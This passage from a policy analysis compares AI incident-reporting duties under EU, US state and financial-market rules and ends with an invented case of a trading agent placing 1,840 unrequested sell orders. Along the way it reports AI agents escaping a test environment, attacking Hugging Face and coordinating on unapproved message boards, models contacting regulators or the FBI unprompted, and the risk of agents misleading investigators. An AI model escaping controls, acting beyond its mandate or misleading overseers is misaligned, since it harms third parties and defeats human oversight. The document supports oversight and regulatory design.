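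A company that ignored the demand would therefore probably break no law, but it might still face consequences. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead the task force, and the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers about the safety of their products. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, another task force leader, said that developers must notify the government when problems arise and pointed to existing product-liability law.

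The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting but gave Emil Michael, a defence official, the job of building a reporting system for the laboratories. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, he was still describing progress on reporting standards on 12 November. So for at least a month, companies were under an order to report immediately but had no agreed standard for what to report.

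The accord's deadlines concern controls inside the companies. The signatories promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee that checks their compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An auditor may find an incident that the company missed, but these commitments don't by themselves oblige anyone to report it to a regulator.

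Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, describes two bipartisan bills introduced on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act would require advanced developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to slow or shut off their systems, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. CNA mentions a further bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Of the three, this bill would come closest to covering near-misses. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts.

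### How the laws apply to the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test of these laws because it was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents and happened while both the California and EU rules were in force. According to GovAI, California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This makes sense for the three categories that depend on harm, since the attack hurt nobody and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

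It is less clear whether the deception category covers this incident. The agents left their test environment through an unknown software flaw and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But exploiting a flaw is not obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer. A state that wants reports of escapes like this one should include them explicitly in its definition rather than rely on the word "deceptive".

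In the EU, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the attack may not have been a serious incident, since it caused none of the listed harms. They cite *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), but its authors, Bastians and Herbosch, think this attack was reportable and that future ones may not be.

The case for a duty to report is stronger for OpenAI than for a company outside the Code of Practice, because the Code specifically lists cyberattacks. The intruder also took passwords and access keys and reached some internal datasets at Hugging Face. If those datasets held personal data, the attack might have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

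According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), other lawyers object that the Act doesn't apply to testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for the agents to leave the laboratory. If the objection succeeds, Article 55 could miss most of the incidents made public in 2026, since nearly all of them arose in training or testing. That would be odd for a law about the most dangerous models, because developers often remove a model's safeguards during testing.

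OpenAI did not report two other cases. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. In the other case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

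A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. The lack of a report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. If the agents only fetched public files, there was probably nothing serious to report. If they tried to exploit the flaw and failed, the event was a near-miss, which Article 55 doesn't cover. As Euractiv suggests, OpenAI seems to read the reporting duty narrowly, and the current wording leaves room for that reading.

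The AI Office has begun to use the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about their summer incidents. It found these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover outside evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

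Fischer and Presta say that the AI Office "opened an investigation", and Constantin relays a similar description from Euronews. Neither source describes any official step beyond the requests for information, or reports a formal proceeding that could end in a fine for the incidents themselves. However, the Commission can fine a provider for answering the requests incorrectly or incompletely.

The victim of an agent's attack has much clearer reporting duties than the agent's developer. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation must report a breach of personal data whether a person or an agent caused it. It normally has 72 hours from discovering the breach, but need not report one that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. So the attacked company may have to report even though the company running the agent does not.

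### AI laws beside financial rules

The table sets the AI laws beside two financial duties that depend on suspicion, the STOR and the US SAR.

| Point | EU AI Act | US state AI laws | STOR (EU and UK) | SAR (US brokers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion or harm | Mostly serious harm that has happened | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | Reasonable suspicion | Reason to suspect |
| Attempts and near-misses | Generally not covered | Only some cases of deception | Attempts covered | Attempted transactions covered |
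| Deadline | 2 to 15 days in Article 73 and the Code | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Without delay | 30 days, or up to 60 if there is no suspect |
| Who reports | The developer; deployers of high-risk systems pass on what they know | The developer | Brokers, fund managers, professional traders and venues | Brokers |
| Follow-up | The provider investigates and corrects; updates every four weeks under the Code | California publishes anonymous summaries from 2027 | The firm keeps its analysis for five years; the regulator may investigate | The broker keeps its evidence for five years; investigators may ask for it |

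Financial rules and AI laws require reports of different actions. If an agent places large orders and cancels them, its broker must file a STOR on reasonable suspicion. Under the AI laws, the broker and the developer could both watch the agent do this for a year without having to report it to anyone. If an agent instead breaks into another company's computers but never trades, there is no order to report in a STOR, but the developer may have to tell the AI Office within five days.

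Financial rules on attempts cover only conduct that the law prohibits, such as attempted manipulation, so they don't cover every near-miss. If a faulty agent tries to send the same order four times and the firm's limit blocks three of them, nobody has attempted market abuse, so neither the financial regulator nor the AI Office sees the near-miss.

Most reporting deadlines in the AI laws start after the harm, although they look shorter than the deadline in the US rule on suspicious activity. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. A duty like California's, if defined widely enough to cover that breach, would still have required a report in about half that time.

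A broker's STOR also usually concerns a client's orders, not the broker's own faults. An AI developer has to report on its own product, and a report can lead to fines and lawsuits, so the developer has a stronger reason to decide that an event falls below the threshold. Lawmakers can't assume that developers will report as readily as brokers do, even under an identical rule.

The EU's AI rules on follow-up suit agents better than the financial rules do. A STOR helps a regulator find and punish an abuser, but the rule behind it doesn't require the broker to find out why an agent behaved as it did or to fix it, whereas Article 73 of the AI Act requires both. The best arrangement for a trading agent would combine the financial rule's early trigger for reporting with the investigation required by the AI Act. The UK's Principle 11 already lets the FCA ask for something close to this.

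### GovAI's seven proposals

The GovAI paper, written by Zaheed Kara, sets out changes to the state and EU laws:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near-misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
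6. Encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbour arrangements, which would protect companies that report in good faith.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The proposals on near-misses and testing would make the most difference to the cases of 2026. If both were adopted, they would answer the argument about the research exemption, and the law would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the visa forms and probably RubyGems. Adding near-misses alone might achieve little, because lawyers could still argue that the law didn't cover a failed escape from a test.

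GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them. A compulsory investigation would cost far more than a report, so it makes sense to reserve it for a few events a year, as GovAI's phrase "sufficiently serious" implies.

These changes would improve reports from laboratories but do little for reporting on customer use. They apply to developers of frontier models, so a broker whose agent made 400 unrequested sales would still have no AI-specific duty to report them. The developer couldn't report the sales either unless it learned of them. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring any firm that runs agents for customers to tell the developer about control incidents, much as Article 26(5) does for high-risk systems.

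### Incidents with several agents

A reporting rule designed to find one faulty system will miss harm that arises from interactions between systems. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, find this flaw in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which they say assumes that one system causes each incident on one occasion. They cite the 2010 flash crash, the German petrol stations, and simulations in which language models that shared a fishery or a pasture used it up faster.

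They extend the argument to harm that builds up over many small steps. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a state-linked group split its work into innocent-looking tasks and gave them to Claude. A monitor that judged each task separately would have found little to report.

The paper's criticism of the draft is sound, but its proposed remedy would not cover its own market examples, share trading and petrol pricing. Neither is a high-risk use, so better guidance on Article 73 would not make anyone report them. The Act's wording is also broader than the paper suggests, because it covers a system that "indirectly" leads to harm, and such a system could be one of several causes. Tacit collusion is a harder problem, because a widespread infringement has to be contrary to EU law and tacit collusion may not be.

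Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want confidential channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers, because each provider may see only part of an event. Where no trading venue sees the whole pattern, as with goods sold in online shops, an outsider who notices something strange may be the only source of a report.

### The case against wider duties

The simplest objection is the amount of work involved. Latham & Watkins call the Commission's reporting template "extensive" and warn that the short deadlines require firms to keep their documentation up to date. A company of Google's size can easily handle this, but a small developer may need the engineer who could fix the fault to fill in the form instead. The problem is worse for a bank, which might send different accounts of one event to a data protection authority, a financial supervisor and the AI Office.

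Wider duties could also produce more reports than a regulator can read, since a single large broker might have thousands of reportable actions a year. A regulator could reduce the number without losing track of near-misses by asking for an immediate report only when an agent defeated at least one control, and for a quarterly count of attempts that the controls stopped. The count would show whether attempts were becoming more common. Firms would need a shared definition of what to count, or the counts would not be comparable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats both near-misses and events that caused harm as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

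The fear of lawsuits is the most serious objection. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. This information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown.

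He is right about the incentive, but the present system also encourages silence. A company with no duty to report can keep an incident quiet and hope that nobody finds it. Outside researchers did find the agents' activity in the RubyGems case, but outsiders are much less likely to find anything in a deployer's private logs. Chris Parker, another professor Buie-Moltz interviewed, compares the problem to product recalls, in which companies sometimes discover defects that customers and regulators can't observe. Regulators of such products require companies to report certain defects, and they don't treat every recall as an offence.

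Laseter's argument therefore counts more against automatic penalties than against a duty to report. The White House task force also seems to have moved away from penalties. In October it warned of unspecified consequences for companies that reported late. By November its officials were urging agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reports, according to Shorouk News, which cites Bloomberg and an unnamed official.

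## Making a confidential report that a regulator can use

A firm's first report should state what the firm can already prove about its agent's action, and the firm can explain the cause later. The firm also needs to know who will see the report and whether anyone can use it in court, because a compliance officer who fears a lawsuit will write as little as possible.

### What to send first

The STOR form has sections for the reporting firm, the orders, the reasons for suspicion, the suspected person, and other information and attachments. The *STOR template*, the copy of the form from the Danish regulator Finanstilsynet, also covers the firm's relationship with the suspect. Under the European Commission's rules on STORs, firms should give identifying details at the outset, because follow-up questions from the regulator may compromise its investigation. They can attach a list of the orders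 with prices and volumes.

Some fields will have no answer yet. On the EU's form for crypto-assets, the Official Journal of the European Union's *STOR template* (2025), firms write "NA" in such fields and briefly explain why. The same practice would help in any report about an agent. "Model version: NA, the vendor has not replied since Tuesday" is more useful than a blank because the regulator knows whom to ask.

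According to act legal, the Commission's template for incidents involving the most capable AI models calls for a first report covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can later add the root cause and any related pattern, such as earlier near-misses. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

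A broker could stage its reports in the same way, but it can't hold back facts it already has. It should also number each version, because the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out. If the versions aren't numbered, a regulator may keep relying on a claim that the broker has since corrected.

A report needs to describe the repair as carefully as the fault. OpenAI filed an EU report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and a Commission spokesman stressed that companies must be precise about remedies. "We revoked the agent's trading key at 10:31" is precise in a way that "we have taken appropriate steps" is not.

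### The facts special to agents

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a full description of an agent can include its memory, tools, software versions, connected agents and every message it exchanged. Nobody can assemble all that in a day, so the table shows one way a trading firm could divide the information.

| Fact | In the first report | In a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Developer, model name, and version at the time of the event | Recent changes to the model or system prompt |
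| Mandate | The instruction in its exact wording, if the firm has it | Who set it, and how the agent interpreted it |
| Permissions | Accounts, markets and limits the agent had | Why it had any permission it didn't need |
| Human approvals | Who approved the action, or that nobody did | What the approver saw on the screen |
| Present state | Whether the agent is still running, and which credentials still work | The repair and the results of tests |
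| Other deployers | Who supplied the agent, and whether other firms use the same version | The developer's findings at other customers |
| Evidence | What the firm has saved, and when other firms will delete theirs | The relevant logs |

The row on other deployers matters most to people outside the firm. If a vendor's update caused the fault, the regulator may need to warn 30 brokers that afternoon, even if the first broker has already fixed its own copy.

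The firm should also name the source of each fact. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people involved in an incident may give different accounts of it. A customer may say that she asked only for advice, while the agent's log contains an instruction to trade. The report should include both her statement and the log entry, and leave the regulator to compare them.

The paper's experts also expect attacks on the reporting systems, so a firm should send only the relevant extract of a log, along with a cryptographic hash of the full log. If the regulator asks for the rest, it can use the hash to check that nobody has altered the log since the report.

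### How the law protects a report

| System | Who learns of the report | What the reporter gains | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (US) | FinCEN and investigators; telling the customer is a crime | Immunity from private lawsuits over the report | Government action against the firm |
| STOR (EU and UK) | The regulator, and staff who need to know | No liability for passing on the information | The firm's own market abuse |
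| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | NASA, which removes names before sharing | No fine or licence suspension for most unintended breaches | Crimes and accidents |
| EU AI Act | The authorities, which must protect trade secrets | Confidentiality | Fines and lawsuits over the incident |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, who may pass it to other agencies | Exemption from public records requests | Fines and lawsuits over the incident |

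Suspicious activity reports (SARs) have the strongest of the four protections that apply to companies. A broker must refuse to hand over a SAR even if a customer's lawyer demands it in court. But the orders and logs behind it aren't secret, so the customer may still get those. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the broker must have filed in good faith to be immune from liability.

Because a STOR is secret, the broker must not ask questions that would alert the suspect in order to complete it. If the suspect runs her own agent, the broker often can't ask her what she told it to do, and has to write "NA" instead of describing the mandate. Questioning the agent is no safer, because it may repeat the question to her.

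A firm's own office agents could tip her off too. An agent that answers customers' emails and can search the compliance team's files might mention the STOR in a reply. EU firms must keep STORs from anyone whose job doesn't require them to know, so the simplest precaution is to give no such agent access to those files.

The AI laws protect secrets but don't grant immunity, so a company that reports on time can still face a fine or a lawsuit over the incident. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

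### What aviation does with near-misses

In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early after an ambiguous clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United warned only its own pilots. A deployer that repairs its agent without reporting the problem likewise leaves other users of the same software unwarned.

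The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confide in the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot suspend licences, took over the reports in 1976. An analyst may phone the pilot for details before removing the pilot's name and anything else that could identify them. The pilot gets back a slip that proves the date of the report.

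If the FAA learns of a breach from a source other than the pilot's report, it can still record the violation. It waives the fine or suspension if the breach was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must also have reported the breach to NASA within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

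This is good evidence that professionals will describe their own mistakes when a neutral body protects them, but weaker evidence that companies will. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, while a company also fears how its customers, shareholders and the courts will react, and the aviation system offers no protection against that. Removing a company's name may not hide its identity. Anyone in the business would recognise Robinhood in a report about an agent platform with 150,000 brokerage accounts.

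Aviation's confidential reporting system, which removes names, suits near-misses because the reader needs to know which AI model and control failed but rarely needs the firm's name. Reports of suspected offences need names, secrecy and a recipient with the power to act, because a regulator can't investigate spoofing by an unnamed trader. NASA, which runs the aviation system, passes on reports of crimes with the names intact. A firm must decide whether it suspects an offence before choosing a channel, and a near-miss report never replaces a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR).

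NIST could collect confidential reports about AI agents in the United States, as NASA does for aviation, because it can't fine anyone. The federal practices already provide channels for sharing near-misses with NIST, NSA and CISA, as Hoefer notes, but they give the sender no immunity.

Opinions differ on whether near-miss reports should be mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says voluntary channels are generally better for these reports, and that very broad duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would bear the cost of mandatory reporting, but others have reached a similar view. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports of deaths and other serious events while keeping near-miss reports voluntary. Few users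 would tell the government about an incident like one the article mentions, in which an agent bought eggs when its user had asked it only to check prices.

When reporting is voluntary, nobody knows what goes unreported. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. For agents, that could mean requiring a count of near-misses while keeping detailed accounts voluntary and anonymous.

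### Candour and liability

The case for a safe harbour, which protects firms that report in good faith, is that a firm may otherwise expect to lose less by staying silent. Suppose a broker discovers that its agent overcharged customers by €3 million, and thinks there is a one in five chance that anyone else will notice. If a report would certainly lead to claims for the full amount, reporting would cost the broker €3 million, while silence has an expected cost of €600,000. Either a large extra penalty for concealment or a lower penalty for firms that report early could change that.

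An opinion piece in Independent Australia argues for the lower penalty, along with fuller confidential reports for regulators and standardised summaries for the public.

The case against a safe harbour is that other people may bear the losses. If the broker's report cancelled its customers' claims, the customers would lose €3 million so that the regulator could get the report. A firm might also take less care if a prompt report would excuse the result, or it could claim the protection by reporting the day before a newspaper published the story.

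Under a 2022 law Congress passed on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody can use a compulsory report, or drafts written only to prepare it, as evidence in a trial, but the logs and other facts remain available. The same rule would suit reports about agents well, because it protects frank writing without excusing the conduct. Lawmakers could also reduce fines for firms that report early, preserve their logs and fix the fault, unless they knew of the fault and kept the agent running, while leaving victims' claims intact.

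Legal protection won't produce reports from firms that find reporting too much trouble. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) say that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend less burdensome ways to report, strong rules on conflicts of interest, and reporting that covers the whole chain of deployment. When a firm runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on its own computers, the developer may not see anything the agent does.

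### When heavier fines bring less information

Heavy fines for failing to report can lead to a regulator receiving too many reports that nobody has thought about. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this for money laundering in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). In his model, a bank monitors transactions, judges how suspicious each one is, and decides which to report. The authority sees the reports but not the bank's judgments, and it fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be criminal.

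The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a broker finds 1,000 odd orders in a year. Its reviewers think that 20 of them have a 50% chance of being market abuse, 180 have a 5% chance, and 800 have a 0.25% chance. The expected total is 21 cases of abuse. Each report costs the broker €500. If it doesn't report a real case, there is a 10% chance that the regulator finds out and imposes a fine *F*.

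If an order has a probability *p* of being abuse, not reporting it has an expected cost of 0.1*pF*. The broker reports when this exceeds €500, which means *p* is greater than 5,000/*F*. A higher fine therefore leads the broker to report at a lower level of suspicion. Suppose also that the regulator has staff for 50 investigations a year and can't tell a strong report from a weak one.

| Fine for silence | Broker reports above | Reports | Real cases among them | Real cases the regulator finds |
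|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| €20,000 | 25% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| €200,000 | 2.5% | 200 | 19 | About 5 |
| €4 million | 0.125% | 1,000 | 21 | About 1 |

If the fine is too small to matter, the broker reports nothing. At €20,000, it reports the 20 strongest cases, and the regulator can investigate them all. At €4 million, it reports all 1,000 orders, and the regulator has to pick 50 at random to investigate. The regulator then misses almost all of the real cases, even though the broker reported every one.

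A broker that reports everything gains nothing from careful review, so it may stop paying for reviewers. The authority would then lose the judgement that made the broker's reports useful.

Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of €1,500 raises the cost of a report to €2,000. With a fine of €200,000, the broker would then report only orders with more than a 10% chance of being abuse, which brings the number of reports back to 20. A fee would be a bad idea for near-misses, though, since firms already have little reason to report them.

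Takáts found that US data on money laundering were consistent with his model, but other evidence on the use of SARs is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the SARs that the surveyed banks filed. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further. But when the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, 72% said they had used reports from the anti-money-laundering system in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

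These figures can all be right. An investigator may search the database for a name, find a report that nobody had opened for three years, and never contact the bank. A large archive is much more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding a new one.

When the model is applied to AI agents, its weakest assumption is that all reports look alike. A regulator that receives order lists and tool calls in a standard format can sort them itself, so it could handle more reports than the authority in Takáts's model. Without that format, the safer way to limit the number of reports is to narrow the conditions that trigger one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits fundamental-rights reports to significant, large-scale infringements, so that authorities don't receive a stream of reports that need no action.

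### Employees who report

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a firm has hidden an alert. The employee's protection depends on what they report and to whom.

In the United States, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The CFTC runs a similar programme for futures. Federal law forbids retaliation, but in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the main protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only the head of compliance has to rely on other laws, which don't cover every firm.

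The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, including those on financial markets and, since August 2026, the AI Act. The authority that receives a report normally has to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a secure tip line that accepts anonymous messages. In the UK, the FCA takes confidential reports from staff but pays no rewards.

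California's SB 53 protects a narrow group, the employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done in response. The law does not protect a broker's risk officer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators. Protecting outsiders matters too, because they found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki.

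Most of these laws protect reports of illegal conduct. An engineer who sees a trading agent defeat two controls without placing an order may have no breach to report, and so no protection. Lawmakers could extend the same protection to anyone who reasonably reports a control incident or near-miss.

Contracts can discourage people from reporting even where the law protects them. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements improperly discouraged employees from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to do so. A firm can avoid this doubt by stating in every employment contract that confidentiality doesn't apply to reports to an authority.

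### Agents that report

An agent sees its own tool calls before any reviewer does. In the paper that proposed agent identifiers, Chan and colleagues also discuss incident reporting systems for agents, which could take reports from agents as well as from people. The advantage of reports from agents is speed, since an agent that notices it has sent an order twice could alert someone within a second.

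Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model, describes a 2025 test in which the model had a simulated job at a drug company, an email tool and an instruction to act boldly according to its values. It found evidence of falsified trial data and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration without asking anyone. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

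*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on staged cases of misconduct. How often they contacted outsiders varied widely between model families. The rate rose when the instructions encouraged moral behaviour and fell when the agent had a more complex task or other obvious things to do. Whether a regulator received a report would therefore depend on the wording of a prompt as well as on the seriousness of the misconduct.

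A model can also make a false report that it appears to believe. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation by Andon Labs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mismanaged a vending-machine business and decided to close it. When the simulation kept charging the ordinary daily fee of $2, the model tried to report a cyber financial crime to the FBI. No message left the simulation, unlike the false tip that reached the Philadelphia police.

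Even a low error rate would be a serious problem with so many agents in use. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts produced one false report a year, that would be about 40 times as many reports as the suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) the FCA received in 2025. An attacker could also plant text that made many agents report an innocent company. An agent may also leave out its own part in an incident. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way yet to prevent this.

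Agents should report to a named person inside the firm, who checks the claim against the logs and decides what to send. This also fits EU law, which requires firms to use human analysis to identify suspicious orders. It is unclear whether a US broker would keep its immunity if software filed a false suspicious activity report that no employee had approved. However, reporting internally lets the firm suppress the agent's warning. Storing each warning in a log that managers can't edit would at least leave evidence for an inspector or a whistleblower.

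### What the authority needs

A regulator that receives an agent's logs needs staff who can interpret them and who know, for example, that a reasoning trace may misstate why the agent acted and that a missing tool call may be a logging fault. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That unit oversees companies with thousands of engineers. A financial regulator could start with a small team that supports its existing market abuse staff, who already understand trading orders.

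The regulator's staff also need the right to see evidence that the firm did not attach to its report. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes enforceable access to evidence for supervising authorities and independent evaluators, along with emergency powers to halt dangerous systems. Of the 40 AI laws and other governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. Financial regulators can already order a broker to stop trading, but they may still have to go through the broker to get anything from the developer.

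Matching reports of the same event is harder than reading them. By September 2023, the public AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, about five for each, according to Dixon and Frase. Editors could group these reports because they named the companies and described the events. Confidential reports from a broker, an exchange and a developer may describe the same event in different terms. They would be much easier to match if they all included the time in UTC, the developer, the model version, the agent's identifier if it has one, and the system it affected.

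*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue for better information-sharing requirements. An authority with reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face could have connected them by time and target. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so there may have been no OpenAI report to match before then.

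AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another under an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how much they use it. The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, so a fault that made trading agents repeat their orders would probably fall outside it.

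Reports about an agent also may not reach every country where it operates. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider reports to the authority of the EU country where the incident occurred or, if that is unknown, where the deployer has its business. One faulty update could therefore lead to reports in a dozen countries. The regulator that receives a STOR must pass it to the regulators of the trading venues concerned, which works well for orders within the EU. Outside the EU, securities regulators in most large markets have agreed to help one another with investigations, but usually one of them has to ask. A regulator can't ask about a foreign case it doesn't know about, so a shared list of faulty model versions, without firms' names, would be useful.

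Firms will put more effort into reports if they can tell that someone reads them. NASA publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons from pilots' reports, and the FCA discusses good and bad suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) in its *Market Watch* newsletter. Neither has to reveal an investigation to do this. A regulator that receives reports about AI agents could send each firm a short reply stating whether its report was complete and which field the regulator most needed. Every few months, it could also tell all firms which faults had appeared more than once.

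## A worked case: one trading agent from alert to report

The following case is invented. An investment firm in Frankfurt executes share orders for clients, and its sister company in New York is a registered US broker. On Tuesday 17 November 2026, a US pension fund asks the New York broker to buy 60,000 shares in a company listed in Paris. The broker passes the order to Frankfurt, where an execution agent decides how to split it and when to trade. The agent runs on a model that the firm rents from a US developer. The agent is instructed to buy the shares before noon at the lowest average price it can get.

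Over 22 minutes the agent places 1,840 orders to sell the share, or one every 0.7 seconds, although nobody told it to place any sell orders. It cancels 1,828 of them (99.3%), and none of them trades. Meanwhile it buys the 60,000 shares in 12 orders of 5,000 each. The first order fills at €20.00 a share and each later one fills two cents lower than the one before, ending at €19.78. Compared with buying everything at the first price, this saves the pension fund €6,600 at the expense of the sellers.

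### The log

| Time in Paris | What the firm did | The alternative | What a mistake would look like afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02, first order | It had let the agent sell as well as buy, in case the agent needed to reverse an excess purchase | Allow only purchases on a client's order to buy, which would have blocked all 1,840 sell orders | Nobody can tell the regulator why the agent had permission to sell |
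| 10:17, alert | Its software noticed that the agent had cancelled over 95% of its orders in 15 minutes, and alerted a named risk officer | Let the alert block the agent automatically | Hundreds of orders follow the alert, and no record shows that anyone read it |
| 10:24, shutdown | The risk officer blocked the agent's orders and cancelled the 12 still open, but left its program running | Stop every agent on the desk | Orders keep arriving through another login, or other clients' trades stay half finished |
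| 10:31, evidence saved | Staff copied the agent's memory, permissions and log, shut it down, revoked its trading key, and asked the developer to keep its records | Let an engineer repair the agent first | The only copy of the permissions dates from after the repair |
| 11:10, first review | A compliance officer replayed the orders beside the purchases | Start by asking the agent why it sold | The file's only innocent explanation comes from the agent |
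| 13:40, suspicion formed | The head of compliance recorded a suspicion of manipulation and the reasons for it | Wait for the developer to explain the cause | Minutes from December record a suspicion based entirely on facts from 17 November |
| 15:20, report sent | The firm sent a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) with the cause still open | Send a complete report in December | The firm has to justify a month's delay |
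| 16:00, facts shared | The firm told the New York broker and the developer what the agent had done, without mentioning the STOR | Tell them when the investigation ends | The broker misses a deadline of its own |

The firm's worst decision was to wait for a person to act on the alert. At its average rate, the agent placed about 585 more orders in the seven minutes before the shutdown. An automatic block can do harm when an agent quotes prices to the whole market, but here a trader could easily have finished the client's purchase by hand.

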